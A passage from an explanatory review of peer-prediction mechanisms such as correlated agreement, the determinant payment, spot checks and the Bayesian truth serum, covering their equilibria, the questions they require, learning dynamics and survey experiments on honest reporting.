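- A mechanism is *informed-truthful* if no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and every pair that includes an uninformed strategy pays strictly less.
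- A mechanism is *strongly truthful* if honesty pays strictly more than every other pair of strategies, except that both agents may use the same relabelling and earn as much.

The exception is necessary because reports alone cannot reveal a shared relabelling. Informed truthfulness also lets other strategies tie with truth-telling, but only if they require the agents to look at the items.

Correlated agreement is always informed-truthful as long as the signals are correlated. To prove this, suppose an agent who sees i reports F(i), and a peer who sees j reports G(j). Their expected payment is the sum, over all signal pairs, of

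Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j))

where S is 1 or 0. When both are honest, S is 1 exactly where Δ is positive, so the payment is the sum of all the positive entries. Any other strategies also multiply each entry by 1 or 0, and no such choice can produce a larger sum. If one agent always gives the same answer, S no longer depends on her signal, so each column of Δ contributes a multiple of its own sum, which is zero. Randomising doesn't help, because it only averages over fixed strategies.

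For this proof, the designer needs to know only the signs, and the agents don't have to know the numbers either. Agents can differ in skill as long as every pair has the same signs. They also don't have to use the same strategy on every question, provided that the designer shuffles the questions and agents cannot tell them apart. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, an agent who changes her strategy between questions expects the same payment as if she had used the average of those strategies throughout.

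### Why similar answers prevent strict honesty

Suppose agents label photos as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". The first two are easy to confuse, and the delta matrix is:

| | Ape | Monkey | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Monkey | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Leopard | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |

The rows for "ape" and "monkey" have the same signs, so correlated agreement scores the two words identically. Honest agents earn 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.36. They also earn 0.36 if they write "monkey" for every ape, so they have no reason to tell the two apart. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals *clustered*.

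The designer might try to break the tie by giving only half credit when one agent writes "ape" and the other "monkey". Honesty then becomes a strict equilibrium, because an agent with an honest peer earns less if it fails to distinguish the two animals. But honest agents now earn 0.33, while two agents who write "monkey" for both animals still earn 0.36.

No other scores for the pairs of reports would solve the problem. If exact matches on "ape" and "monkey" earn no more in total than mixed pairs, one agent can swap the two words without earning less. If exact matches earn more, both agents can gain by using one word for both animals. Shnayder and colleagues use these comparisons to prove that no payment of this type is strongly truthful for delta matrices of this form, even if the designer knows every entry.

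The same thing happens whenever there are only two possible truths, errors are independent, and each of three or more answers is evidence for one truth or the other. The delta entry for two answers is then positive if both are evidence for the same truth, so the answers fall into two clusters. For example, when the buyers call a product "excellent", "fine" or "poor", correlated agreement would give them a reason to separate "poor" from the other two, but no reason to choose carefully between "excellent" and "fine".

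Ordered grades can be easier to tell apart. If each grade on a five-point scale is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, no two rows of the correlation matrix have the same pattern of signs. In the course data, about half the questions had no clustered signals.

### Learning the signs

If the designer doesn't know the signs, she can estimate them from the reports. In the method proposed by Shnayder and colleagues, she randomly splits the questions into two halves, calculates a delta matrix from each, and scores each half using the signs from the other. An agent's reports on a question therefore never affect the signs used to score that question.

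Agents might still try to influence the signs through their other reports. This gains them little, because honest reports scored with the true signs already earn the sum of the positive entries, which is the most any combination of reports and signs can earn. With finite data some estimated signs may be wrong, so the guarantee is only that, with high probability, no joint strategy beats honesty by more than a small margin ε. For n possible answers, the number of questions required grows in proportion to n³/ε².

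Signs are much easier to learn than error rates. With two reports on each of 100 items in the running example, the estimate of 0.0576 has a standard error of about 0.02, so its sign would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The same number of items was far too small to estimate the error rates precisely.

With estimated signs, a peer who swaps the answers also reverses the signs, so an honest agent still earns 0.1152. Kong points out that, with unlimited questions, this version makes honesty a dominant strategy, although Shnayder and colleagues did not claim this.

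### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck found a general principle behind such payments, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) summarises: pay each agent the *mutual information* between her report and her peer's. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Its standard form, due to Claude Shannon, is the sum over all pairs of reports of

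Pr(x, y) × log[Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))]

The mutual information between two agents' reports is zero when the reports are independent. An agent who misreports is processing her signal without seeing her peer's, and such processing can never increase the mutual information. This property, the *data processing inequality*, makes honesty a best strategy whatever the peer does.

In the running example, the reports of two honest observers share 0.050 units of information, measured with natural logarithms. If one observer changes half of her "low" verdicts to "high", this falls to 0.021. If she swaps the two answers every time, it stays at 0.050, because her peer's reports are still just as predictable from hers.

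Other measures satisfy the same inequality. One is the sum of the positive delta entries, which is the reward honest agents receive under correlated agreement, so that mechanism fits the principle too.

The designer sees only a limited number of reports, not the underlying probabilities, yet her payment has to equal the mutual information on average. No such payment exists for Shannon's formula. The probability of any particular set of reports on, say, four questions is a product of four probabilities, so the average payment is a polynomial in those probabilities. Shannon's formula contains logarithms and can't be written as a polynomial. The designer can approximate mutual information with many questions, but the guarantee becomes exact only as the number of questions goes to infinity.

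### The determinant mechanism

Kong solved this problem with a measure that is a polynomial. Put the probabilities of all pairs of answers in a square matrix U and take its determinant. With two answers, this is

det U = Pr(both "high") × Pr(both "low") − Pr("high", "low") × Pr("low", "high")

In the running example, det U is 0.666 × 0.106 − 0.114², or 0.0576 again. If an agent misreports according to a table of probabilities T, the determinant becomes det T × det U. Det T lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 or −1 only if the agent reports honestly or relabels the answers consistently. Any other misreporting therefore moves the determinant closer to zero. The observer who changes half of her "low" verdicts has det T = 0.5.

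Kong's payment estimates the square of det U:

1. Two agents answer at least 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers.
2. The designer splits the questions into two groups of at least C.
3. For each group, she makes a table M that counts how often the agents gave each pair of answers.
4. She pays det M₁ × det M₂.

With more than two agents, Kong adds up these payments over all of an agent's peers. She uses two separate groups of questions so that the estimates are independent and their product has the right average. Multiplying them also makes the payment positive when both determinants are negative. In her example, two agents with opposite tastes answer 11 yes-or-no questions. The determinants for the two groups are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24, and neither agent would gain by imitating the other.

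Honesty is a dominant strategy under this payment, and no other joint behaviour pays more on average. The designer doesn't have to know or estimate any signs, and four questions are enough when each has two possible answers. But with only four questions, the payments are mostly luck. Observers in the running example earn 0.0133 on average, and more than 97% of the time they earn nothing. To compensate them for 50 cents of effort per question, the designer would have to multiply the payments by about 150. More questions per group would make the payments steadier.

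Kong has to assume uniform strategies because these payments multiply results from different questions, so Shnayder and colleagues' averaging argument does not apply. According to her later paper on the limits of such measures, a 2026 proof relaxed this assumption by showing that honesty remains a best response even among strategies that look at all the signals together, as long as the other agents use uniform strategies.

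The determinant also distinguishes between some clustered signals. If "ape" and "monkey" each make up a quarter of the labels in the photo example, det U is 0.0027 when both agents are honest and zero when either uses one word for both animals. This is consistent with Shnayder and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns payments that add up scores for single pairs of reports. But honest buyers who choose between "excellent", "fine" and "poor" earn nothing on average, because with three answers and only two possible truths, conditional independence makes det U zero.

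The payments can also rank agents by accuracy. Kong proves that, under conditional independence and with at least three informative agents, differences in expected payments are proportional to differences in quality, which she defines as the squared determinant between an agent's reports and the truth. For yes-or-no questions, this ranks agents by (1 − e+ − e-)², where e+ and e- are the agent's error rates. The designer doesn't need to estimate these error rates to rank the agents. However, someone who is always wrong ranks as highly as someone who is always right.

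### How many questions are necessary

Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that no mechanism can achieve this kind of guarantee with fewer than 2C questions. Her result covers any payment that averages zero when reports are independent and that never rewards uniform misreporting, whatever the signal probabilities. Two agents who rate items from one to five stars must therefore both answer at least ten of the same questions. Correlated agreement needs fewer only because the designer already knows the signs.

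The situation is worse if the agents have different numbers of answers to choose from. Suppose Alice gives a film one to five stars, while Bob only says whether he liked it. With any finite number of questions, any payment to Alice that meets the two requirements must average zero even when both are honest, so the designer cannot reward both of them.

Kong also describes a weaker payment that needs only four questions, however many possible answers each question has. On average it pays the sum of the squared delta entries. It gives an agent no reason to relabel her answers, ignore her signals or mix the two. But with three or more possible answers, it may reward her for merging some of them. In Kong's example, an agent with three possible answers raises her expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by writing the first answer whenever she should write the third.

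### When strict honesty is possible at all

A designer may know more than the signs, or something different. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen ask what she must know before any mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium. Their main result covers *scoring mechanisms*, which pay an agent separately for each report but may use the peers' reports on every question to set each payment.

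With one yes-or-no question, the designer needs a single switching point that works in every world she considers possible. Suppose she knows the error rates in the running example but not whether 80% or 10% of items are good. If 80% are good, an observer who sees "low" expects her peer to say "high" with probability 0.518. If 10% are good, an observer who sees "high" expects her peer to say "high" with probability 0.45. For both observers to answer truthfully, the switching point would have to be above 0.518 and below 0.45, which is impossible, so no single-question payment works in both worlds.

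When each person answers several questions, the switching point can depend on how often peers say "high" on the other questions. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the switching point is 0.78 in the first world and 0.36 in the second, and answering honestly is optimal in both.

Zheng, Yu and Chen's theorem extends this to any finite list of answers. For each possible frequency of the peers' answers, the beliefs that follow from different signals must fit into separate regions of a power diagram, as in the single-question case. The numbers that define the diagram must also change linearly with the probabilities of the peers' possible sets of answers to the other questions. The theorem gives the payments when both conditions hold, and no scoring mechanism works otherwise. Kong's determinant payment is not a scoring mechanism, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it isn't strictly truthful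 because an agent can relabel her answers without losing anything.

They prove a simpler necessary condition for mechanisms of every type. Suppose the designer knows how an agent's reports relate statistically to everyone else's, but the names of the agent's answers have been erased. Strict honesty is possible only if she could restore the names from what she knows. In the running example, knowing that honest signals are positively correlated is enough.

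Some mechanisms ask agents for their beliefs about the truth instead of their signals. With two agents, conditional independence and enough uncertainty about the underlying probabilities, such a mechanism cannot elicit only a summary of an agent's beliefs, such as the average quality she expects on a three-level scale. It has to ask for something equivalent to her full set of probabilities.

### Rewarding contributions to a shared model

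In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each organisation, or *client*, trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The others cannot easily tell whether a client has done the work. The usual measure of its contribution, the *Shapley value*, averages how much the client improves the model when it joins different combinations of other clients. Calculating it takes a lot of computation and normally requires a test set with known answers.

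In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) instead pay clients by comparing their reports. In one version, clients classify the same public set of examples. In another, each model parameter becomes a yes-or-no question, and clients report whether their training raised or lowered that parameter.

They use Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, which rewards exact matches, and call it "knowledge-free" because the server doesn't estimate a delta matrix. They assume that signals are categorical. For yes-or-no answers, this requires only that each client do better than chance and that the usual conditional independence hold.

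Witt and colleagues claim that, with an honest majority, their payment is strictly truthful and fixes a weakness of correlated agreement, which can pay a client in full for reversing all its answers. That weakness depends on how the server gets its signs. In their worked example, the server estimates them only from the reports of one honest client and one that reverses its answers, so it treats consistent disagreement as agreement. If the server knew the signs in advance, correlated agreement would pay exactly what their rule pays for yes-or-no answers, so their improvement comes from assuming the signs. Their rule also needs the honest majority. If 30% of the observers in the running example swapped their answers, honest ones would earn 0.046 on average and the others would lose as much, but if 70% swapped, the honest ones would lose that amount and the others would earn it.

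The method was tested in three settings. On a small image classifier trained by ten clients, its payments were closer on average to exact Shapley values than those of correlated agreement, and they took far less time to compute. In a factory's circuit-board inspection system, with 672 images divided among five clients, the method paid less to a client with poor data. The third setting was fine-tuning language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. The signals were categorical in all ten rounds of training in each field. Clients that did no work earned roughly nothing, and clients that reversed their updates received strongly negative payments.

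Witt and colleagues wrote the dishonest strategies in advance, so the tests show that the payment can separate those strategies from honest work, but not what clients would do if they could search for a more profitable one. A model's parameters are also unlikely to be independent questions, and clients that start from the same model may make the same errors.

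## Why can everyone do well by reporting nothing useful?

Under Miller and colleagues' payment, the observers in the running example each earn 0.848 on average if all of them are honest. If they all write "high" on every item without looking, each earns 0.979 and the designer learns nothing. No observer gains by deviating, because one who writes "low" when her peer writes "high" earns only 0.768.

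This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports carry no information about the truth, but no agent can gain by changing only her own. Such an equilibrium exists under any payment rule that depends only on reports, because an agent can't raise her pay by looking at an item if everyone else ignores the items.

With two agents and a single question whose answer is "high" or "low", some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues credit this result to a 2005 paper by Jurca and Faltings. Honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if matching the peer pays more than failing to match, whichever answer the peer gives. So if we changed one honest agent's report to match her honest peer's whenever they disagreed, her average pay would rise. Every payment she received would then be either the one for agreeing on "high" or the one for agreeing on "low",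 so at least one of these must exceed the honest average. Two agents can earn that payment every time by always giving the corresponding answer.

### What agents can agree on instead

Constant answers are the most obvious way to game such a payment, but there are others. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, worked out every equilibrium of Miller and colleagues' method for yes-or-no signals. There are always between seven and nine, and in each of them all agents use the same strategy. The running example has seven:

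| What every observer does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Always writes "high" | 0.979 |
| Reports "high" honestly, but turns 35% of her "low" verdicts into "high" | 0.877 |
| Reports honestly | 0.848 |
| Writes "high" after seeing "low", and 63% of the time after seeing "high" | 0.776 |
| Writes "high" 69% of the time, whatever she sees | 0.756 |
| Reports "low" honestly, but turns 20% of her "high" verdicts into "low" | 0.754 |
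| Always writes "low" | 0.731 |

The second row may be the most awkward for a designer. These observers look at the items and still give informative reports, but they hide about a third of the bad verdicts and earn more than honest observers.

The table omits *relabelling*, in which everyone swaps the two answers, because these payments treat "high" and "low" differently, so relabelling is not an equilibrium. Under correlated agreement, relabelling earns exactly as much as honesty. But it does less damage than constant answers, because a designer who knows which answer should be more common can swap the answers back.

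Agents can also coordinate on a feature of the item that is easy to observe. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student can quickly see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors. If everyone writes "high" for long essays and "low" for short ones, their reports vary from essay to essay and agree with each other, just as honest grades would. Most theory rules this out by assuming that each agent has only one signal per item.

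Correlated agreement does not prevent this. Suppose half of the items are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and two agents report length without error. They match on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest observers earn 0.1152. Even observers who judged quality perfectly would earn only 0.32, because 80% of the items are good, which makes chance agreement common.

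Reporting a feature that all agents see perfectly pays more than reporting honest judgement, as long as the feature is present on between about 6% and 94% of items. If it is present on half of them, reporting it still pays more even if each agent misreads it up to 26% of the time.

### Using several peers

Comparing an agent with more than one peer gives the designer room to punish suspicious unanimity. Shnayder and colleagues describe a 2009 design by Jurca and Faltings that uses three peers to remove equilibria with constant answers. Here is a payment of this type for the running example:

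| Peers who write "high" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for writing "high" | $0.50 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Pay for writing "low" | $0 | $1 | $0 | $0.20 |

If everyone else writes "high", an agent earns nothing by doing the same and 20 cents by writing "low", so everyone writing "high" is not an equilibrium. Everyone writing "low" is not an equilibrium for the same reason, and relabelling is not one either. Honesty remains an equilibrium because an observer who sees "high" expects 25 cents from reporting it and 19 cents from lying, while one who sees "low" expects 35 cents from reporting it and 32 cents from lying.

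But agents can also randomise. If everyone ignores the items and writes "high" 46% of the time, nobody gains by doing anything else, and each agent earns about 42 cents, more than the 27 cents that honest agents average. According to Kong and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings designed mechanisms in which honesty is usually the only equilibrium where all agents use the same non-random strategy, but they left the analysis of randomised strategies as an open question.

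### Making honesty pay best

Kong and colleagues leave the other equilibria in place but make them pay less than honesty, in two steps. First, they choose the scoring rule that gives honesty the largest possible lead over every equilibrium except constant answers. In the running example, this rule pays $1 for agreeing on "low", 40 cents for agreeing on "high" and nothing for disagreeing. Honest observers average 37 cents, while the best of the other equilibria, leaving out constant answers, pays 35.

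Always writing "low" would still pay $1, so the second step fines each agent whenever all the other agents give the same answer. An agent's own report doesn't affect whether she is fined, so her incentives stay the same. With 60 honest observers, the other 59 are unanimous on only about 0.16% of items, so a $1 fine costs each observer about 0.16 cents per item on average. If everyone always writes "low", each agent ends up with nothing, and if everyone always writes "high", each loses 60 cents per item.

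This requires a fairly large group, because a few honest people will often agree by chance. Kong and colleagues' formula requires 30 observers for the running example. They note that no such design can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium with two agents. The designer also needs to know the prior, as in Miller and colleagues' original method.

The method also cannot always separate honesty from relabelling. Kong and colleagues prove that if both answers are equally common, relabelling is an equilibrium and earns exactly as much as honesty under every scoring rule, because swapping the names leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If one answer is more common, honesty can pay strictly more.

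The fine also applies to agents who all report length perfectly, since they are unanimous on every item. But it almost never applies if they judge length imperfectly. Suppose half the items are long and each of the 60 observers misjudges length 10% of the time. Two observers then agree on 82% of items, but an agent's 59 peers are almost never unanimous, and each agent earns about 57 cents.

Correlated agreement handles constant answers more simply. They earn zero, and the designer needs neither the prior nor a large group. But relabelling answers still earns as much as honesty, and reporting a shared feature can still earn more.

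### Why reports alone cannot rule out shared features

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects all *universal* mechanisms, which work for any group of three or more agents and don't require the designer to know how signals are distributed. For every such mechanism, there are settings in which honest judgement is not the best-paid equilibrium.

The proof swaps the roles of two signals. Suppose a mechanism can elicit either of two signals, and agents earn more when everyone reports signal A than when everyone reports signal B. Now let A be an essay's length and B its quality. Agents earn more by reporting length, because the mechanism's payments depend only on the reports. If judging quality takes effort and seeing length doesn't, agents prefer to report length even when the two signals have identical statistics and the mechanism pays the same for both.

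A designer who knows the statistics of honest reports can reject reports that don't fit them. But she still cannot tell honest reports from reports based on an easily observed feature with the same statistics.

### Checking some items against the truth

A designer can usually get the right answer for some items. For example, a teaching assistant can mark a few essays, and a review site can send an inspector to a few restaurants. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using such *spot checks*. In both, the designer checks each report with some probability and pays for a checked report according to how well it agrees with the trusted answer. For unchecked reports, she pays a flat amount in one scheme and a peer-prediction score in the other.

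Peer prediction can increase the number of checks, even though it uses more information. The running example shows why. Suppose the payments are in dollars, looking at an item costs an observer 2 cents, and the trusted answer is always right. The designer scores checked reports with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, using the trusted answers in place of a peer's. An honest observer matches the truth on 86% of items and would match it by chance on 66.8%, so each check pays her the difference, $0.192 on average. An observer who reports length earns nothing on average from a check.

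If unchecked reports earn flat pay, looking is worthwhile for an agent when 0.192 times the checking probability exceeds 0.02, so the designer has to check about 10.4% of reports. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because an agent's pay doesn't depend on anyone else's report.

Now suppose the designer uses correlated agreement for the unchecked reports. If she checks a share p of them, the two ways of coordinating pay:

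- All agents judge honestly: 0.192p + 0.1152(1 − p) − 0.02
- All agents report length: 0.5(1 − p)

Honesty pays more only if p exceeds 70%. Alternatively, the designer could check so often that a single agent would abandon length even if everyone else kept reporting it, but this takes a p of 75%. The checks have to outweigh whatever agents can earn by agreeing on length, so she can reduce both figures by making the peer payments smaller, but never below the 10.4% that she needs with no peer payments.

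Gao and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds whenever reporting the low-effort feature is an equilibrium that pays more than honest reporting when there are no checks and looking takes no effort. They show that output agreement, correlated agreement, the robust truth serums and several other universal mechanisms meet this condition if the feature takes each possible value equally often. For the robust truth serums, the scoring rule must also treat the answers symmetrically. The result doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' payment, Kong and colleagues' version of it or the original Bayesian truth serum, because none of them is universal.

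For simplicity, the proof assumes a feature that takes no effort to observe, looks the same to everyone and is unrelated to quality, although Gao and colleagues say that their results extend to less extreme cases. If length partly indicated quality, spot checks would need to be more frequent even with flat pay. For example, if people who reported length earned 0.10 on average from a check, the designer would have to check 22% of reports instead of 10.4%.

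How much this counts against peer prediction depends mainly on whether agents would find the shared feature. Gao and colleagues require honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, correlated agreement needs no checks in this example, because an observer whose peers are honest earns 0.1152 for 2 cents of effort. Flat pay would still need a check rate of 10.4%.

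Shnayder and colleagues reply that agents have no reason to switch signals under correlated agreement if the sum of the positive delta entries is larger for the intended signal than for any other signal they could use. In the running example, agents who reported a feature present on only 4% of items would earn 0.077, less than honest observers earn even after the cost of looking. A designer can help meet the condition by choosing questions on which careful people agree and whose answers vary a lot from item to item.

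Gao and colleagues would answer that agents can construct a suitable feature from almost any description. For example, agents could report whether the text has an odd number of words, which is true of about half of all texts. This seems far-fetched for strangers who cannot communicate, but more plausible for classmates or copies of one language model. For strangers, length and neatness are a more realistic worry, because people may settle on them without agreeing to.

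Gao and colleagues also hold the size of the payments fixed and minimise only the number of checks. If the designer can multiply the reward for a checked report by ten, a check rate of about 1% is enough with flat pay. They say that their earlier grading system, which combined checks by teaching assistants with flat pay, worked well over three years of a large class.

Peer comparison can also reduce the checking needed if the designer concentrates it on a few people. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and each student below is scored against students in the layer above. Students in the top layer are honest because they are checked, so the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. The drawback is that students must know which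 layer they are in, so the designer cannot treat everyone alike.

### How little checking is enough

The designer can use fewer checks by making the chance of a check depend on the report, as Meir and colleagues do for students who mark their own exams. These students want high grades for their own sake, so this is not peer prediction, but it shows how much a limited number of checks can achieve without peers.

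In the version where a check reveals a student's exact competence, the designer chooses a cutoff g between 0 and 1. A student who reports g or less gets g without a check. A student who reports a higher score r is checked with probability (r − g)/r. She gets r unless a check shows that her report was false, in which case she gets zero. A student who lies by reporting r escapes the check with probability g/r, so she expects r × g/r = g, however high r is. Honest students always get at least g, so no student gains by lying.

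With a cutoff of 0.5, the designer checks 37.5% of the students who report 0.8 and half of those who report a perfect score. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, she checks about 15% of all students. The drawback is that everyone below the cutoff gets 0.5, which inflates grades by an average of 0.125. If the designer can give liars negative grades, she needs fewer checks.

Meir and colleagues consider schemes in which honesty is a dominant strategy, honest students never get less than they deserve, and penalties have a fixed limit. They prove that for any such scheme, some cutoff gives no more checking and no more inflation.

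### Which equilibrium would agents reach?

Payoffs alone don't determine what people will do, and laboratory studies have produced different results on how often people settle on uninformative reports. In 2016, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes studied what agents would do if they learned from experience. They used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They found that honesty is much more stable under mechanisms that pay more for it than for other strategies.

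Suppose that in the running example some agents are honest, the rest always write "high", and the designer pairs them at random. Under Miller and colleagues' payment, honesty spreads only if more than 65% of agents start out honest. Under correlated agreement, honest agents earn something when paired with each other and the others earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share. But if the dishonest agents report length instead, honesty spreads only if more than 81% start out honest. These figures ignore the effort of looking, which would make honesty harder to sustain.

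In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved a convergence result for two agents who answer a long series of "high" or "low" questions under correlated agreement. In each round, an agent gains 1 if her report matches her peer's current report and loses 1 if it matches the peer's previous one. She can report her true answer, report the opposite, always say "high" or always say "low".

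A common assumption is that learners have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as if they had always chosen the best single option. Feng and colleagues show that this assumption is too weak to ensure useful reports. For any mechanism that looks only at a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can follow a sequence of reports that ignores the items and still have no regret.

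They therefore consider agents who choose between options based on how much each would have earned so far, and who almost always choose an option once it is far ahead. Two such agents end up either both reporting honestly or both swapping the answers. Always giving the same answer cannot get far ahead because its gains and losses cancel. An agent who always writes "high" gains 1 when her peer writes "high" and loses it again in the next round, so her total stays between −1 and 1. If one agent is mostly honest and the other mostly swaps, both lose money until one changes. Once both lean the same way, each round tends to push them further in that direction.

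The theorem doesn't show that honesty is more likely than relabelling, and it leaves out shared features because agents have only the four options. It also assumes that each way of agreeing is more common than each way of disagreeing. The running example narrowly fails to meet this assumption, since both observers see "low" on 10.6% of items, while a given observer is the only one to see "low" on 11.4%.

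Feng and colleagues corrected the theorem after publication. The proof now requires the chance of choosing a trailing option to shrink fast enough as the leader's advantage grows. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the winning option still approaches 1, but agents might never stop occasionally choosing other options. The simulations are weaker evidence because, according to Feng and colleagues, the code used probabilities that violate the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted agreement on constant answers.

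### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares the main mechanisms on yes-or-no questions. Without access to the truth, they can all reward people for reporting a shared feature instead of their honest answers, if that feature's statistics resemble those of honest reports.

| Mechanism | What the designer must know | Guarantee for honesty | Bad equilibria left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing | Equilibrium if each agent thinks her own answer is her peer's most likely one | Constant answers, relabelling, shared features |
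| Miller and colleagues | How often honest reports are "high" and how often they agree | Strict equilibrium | Constant answers, partly honest reports, sometimes relabelling, shared features |
| Three peers (Jurca and Faltings) | How signals are distributed | Usually the only symmetric equilibrium without randomising | Randomised reports, shared features |
| Kong and colleagues | The prior, with a large enough group | Best-paid equilibrium if one answer is more common | Imperfectly seen shared features; others remain but pay less |
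| Peer truth serum | Roughly how common each answer is | Equilibrium if seeing an answer makes it more likely for others | Constant answers, relabelling, shared features |
| Bayesian truth serum | The possible answers, with a very large crowd and a common prior | Strict equilibrium | Constant or random answers, relabelling, shared features |
| Robust truth serum | The possible answers, with three or more people and a common prior | Strict equilibrium | Constant answers, which can pay more than honesty; shared features |
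| Surrogate scoring with estimated error rates | Which answer is more common, with many similar items | Dominant among uniform strategies | Constant answers, which earn nothing; shared features |
| Correlated agreement | Which answers are positively correlated | No joint strategy pays more if agents have only the intended signal | Constant answers, which earn nothing; relabelling; shared features |
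| Determinant payment | Nothing, with at least four shared questions | Dominant among uniform strategies | Constant answers, which earn nothing; relabelling; shared features |
| Random spot checks with flat pay | The truth about some items, and the cost of looking | Dominant if checks are frequent enough | None |

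## What happened when people were paid by these methods?

Experiments with paid participants have measured honesty (whether people report what they think), effort (how much work they put into forming a view), and accuracy (how close their answers come to the truth). A payment can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, someone who glances at an essay and reports her first impression is honest but makes little effort, and a careful, honest forecaster can still be wrong.

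### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

Honesty is hard to measure because usually only the respondent knows what she thinks. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) addressed this by asking people which names, terms and products they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken.

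In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses said whether they recognised each of 72 items and estimated how many others would. Weaver and Prelec told one group that the scoring method rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third of the group would get $25 each. They told the other group that a random third would get $25 each, and asked them to answer honestly. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

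The second experiment, with 117 students online, tied pay directly to the truth serum's information score. Each point was worth $1.50, and participants saw after every item what each answer paid. The comparison group got a flat 25 cents per item, and the bonus for claiming an item rose to 25 cents. The table shows the share of made-up items that people claimed to recognise:

| | Comparison group | Comparison group with bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum with bonus |
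|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Without the bonus, participants under the truth serum still claimed 57% of the real items in the first experiment and 54% in the second, compared with 58% for both comparison groups, so they weren't just saying "no" to everything. Some of their remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. For instance, 43% of these participants thought they recognised the non-existent film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*.

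In the first experiment's truth serum group, claiming a made-up item scored −0.99 on average and admitting ignorance scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the group that had the bonus but no truth serum. There, claiming a made-up item scored 0.23 and admitting ignorance only 0.08, because false claims were more common than people had predicted. This fits the theory, under which honesty is sure to score best only if the others are honest.

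### Did people respond to the formula or to the promise?

Participants in the first experiment saw no scores until they had finished, so they must have been responding to the claim that honesty pays. Those in the second experiment could respond to both the claim and the item-by-item payments.

In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or predictions, and they paid for each answer the amount it had earned under the truth serum in the second experiment. These people claimed 19% of the made-up items, compared with 13% in the second experiment's truth serum group and 24% in its comparison group. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they made fewer than either of those groups, although only the difference from the comparison group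 was statistically significant.

People can learn from the payments alone, but slowly, whereas the claim seems to work from the start. The experiment also made learning easier than usual, because the payments were fixed and came from a mostly honest group. They would have kept penalising false claims even if all 27 people had lied.

Another experiment by Weaver and Prelec shows more clearly the effect of telling people that honesty will be rewarded. They asked 114 people, in four groups, to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were in favour, compared with 47% in a group that was also told the truth serum would reward honesty. A fourth group, which first practised on the recognition questionnaire, was 50% in favour. The 47% group had seen neither the formula nor any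 scores, so they can only have been responding to the experimenters' assurance. In fact, "in favour" was the better-paid answer, with a score of 0.35 compared with −0.10 for "opposed".

The groups averaged fewer than 30 people. Weaver and Prelec mention an earlier study by Barrage and Lee in which the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

Another experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the made-up items, compared with 21% for the truth serum group. There was no group with neither the oath nor the truth serum, so the oath may have helped a little.

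Most real surveys have no made-up items to reveal who is lying. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, anonymously surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about practices that fall short of clear misconduct but can still damage research. Incentives for honesty increased admissions, and the increase was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. The additional admissions look honest, since people have the most reason to hide those practices and little reason to confess to them falsely. But comparing people with and without the incentives can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of being told that honesty would be rewarded. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the truth serum also improved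 honesty in online surveys.

If most of the benefit comes from the assurance, a survey designer could get much of that benefit without an exact formula. But it might not last if respondents found out that some lies paid better.

### Coordinating without talking

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) wanted to know which equilibrium people would choose, so they showed participants the payment table, explained that misreporting was acceptable, and gave no assurance that honesty would pay.

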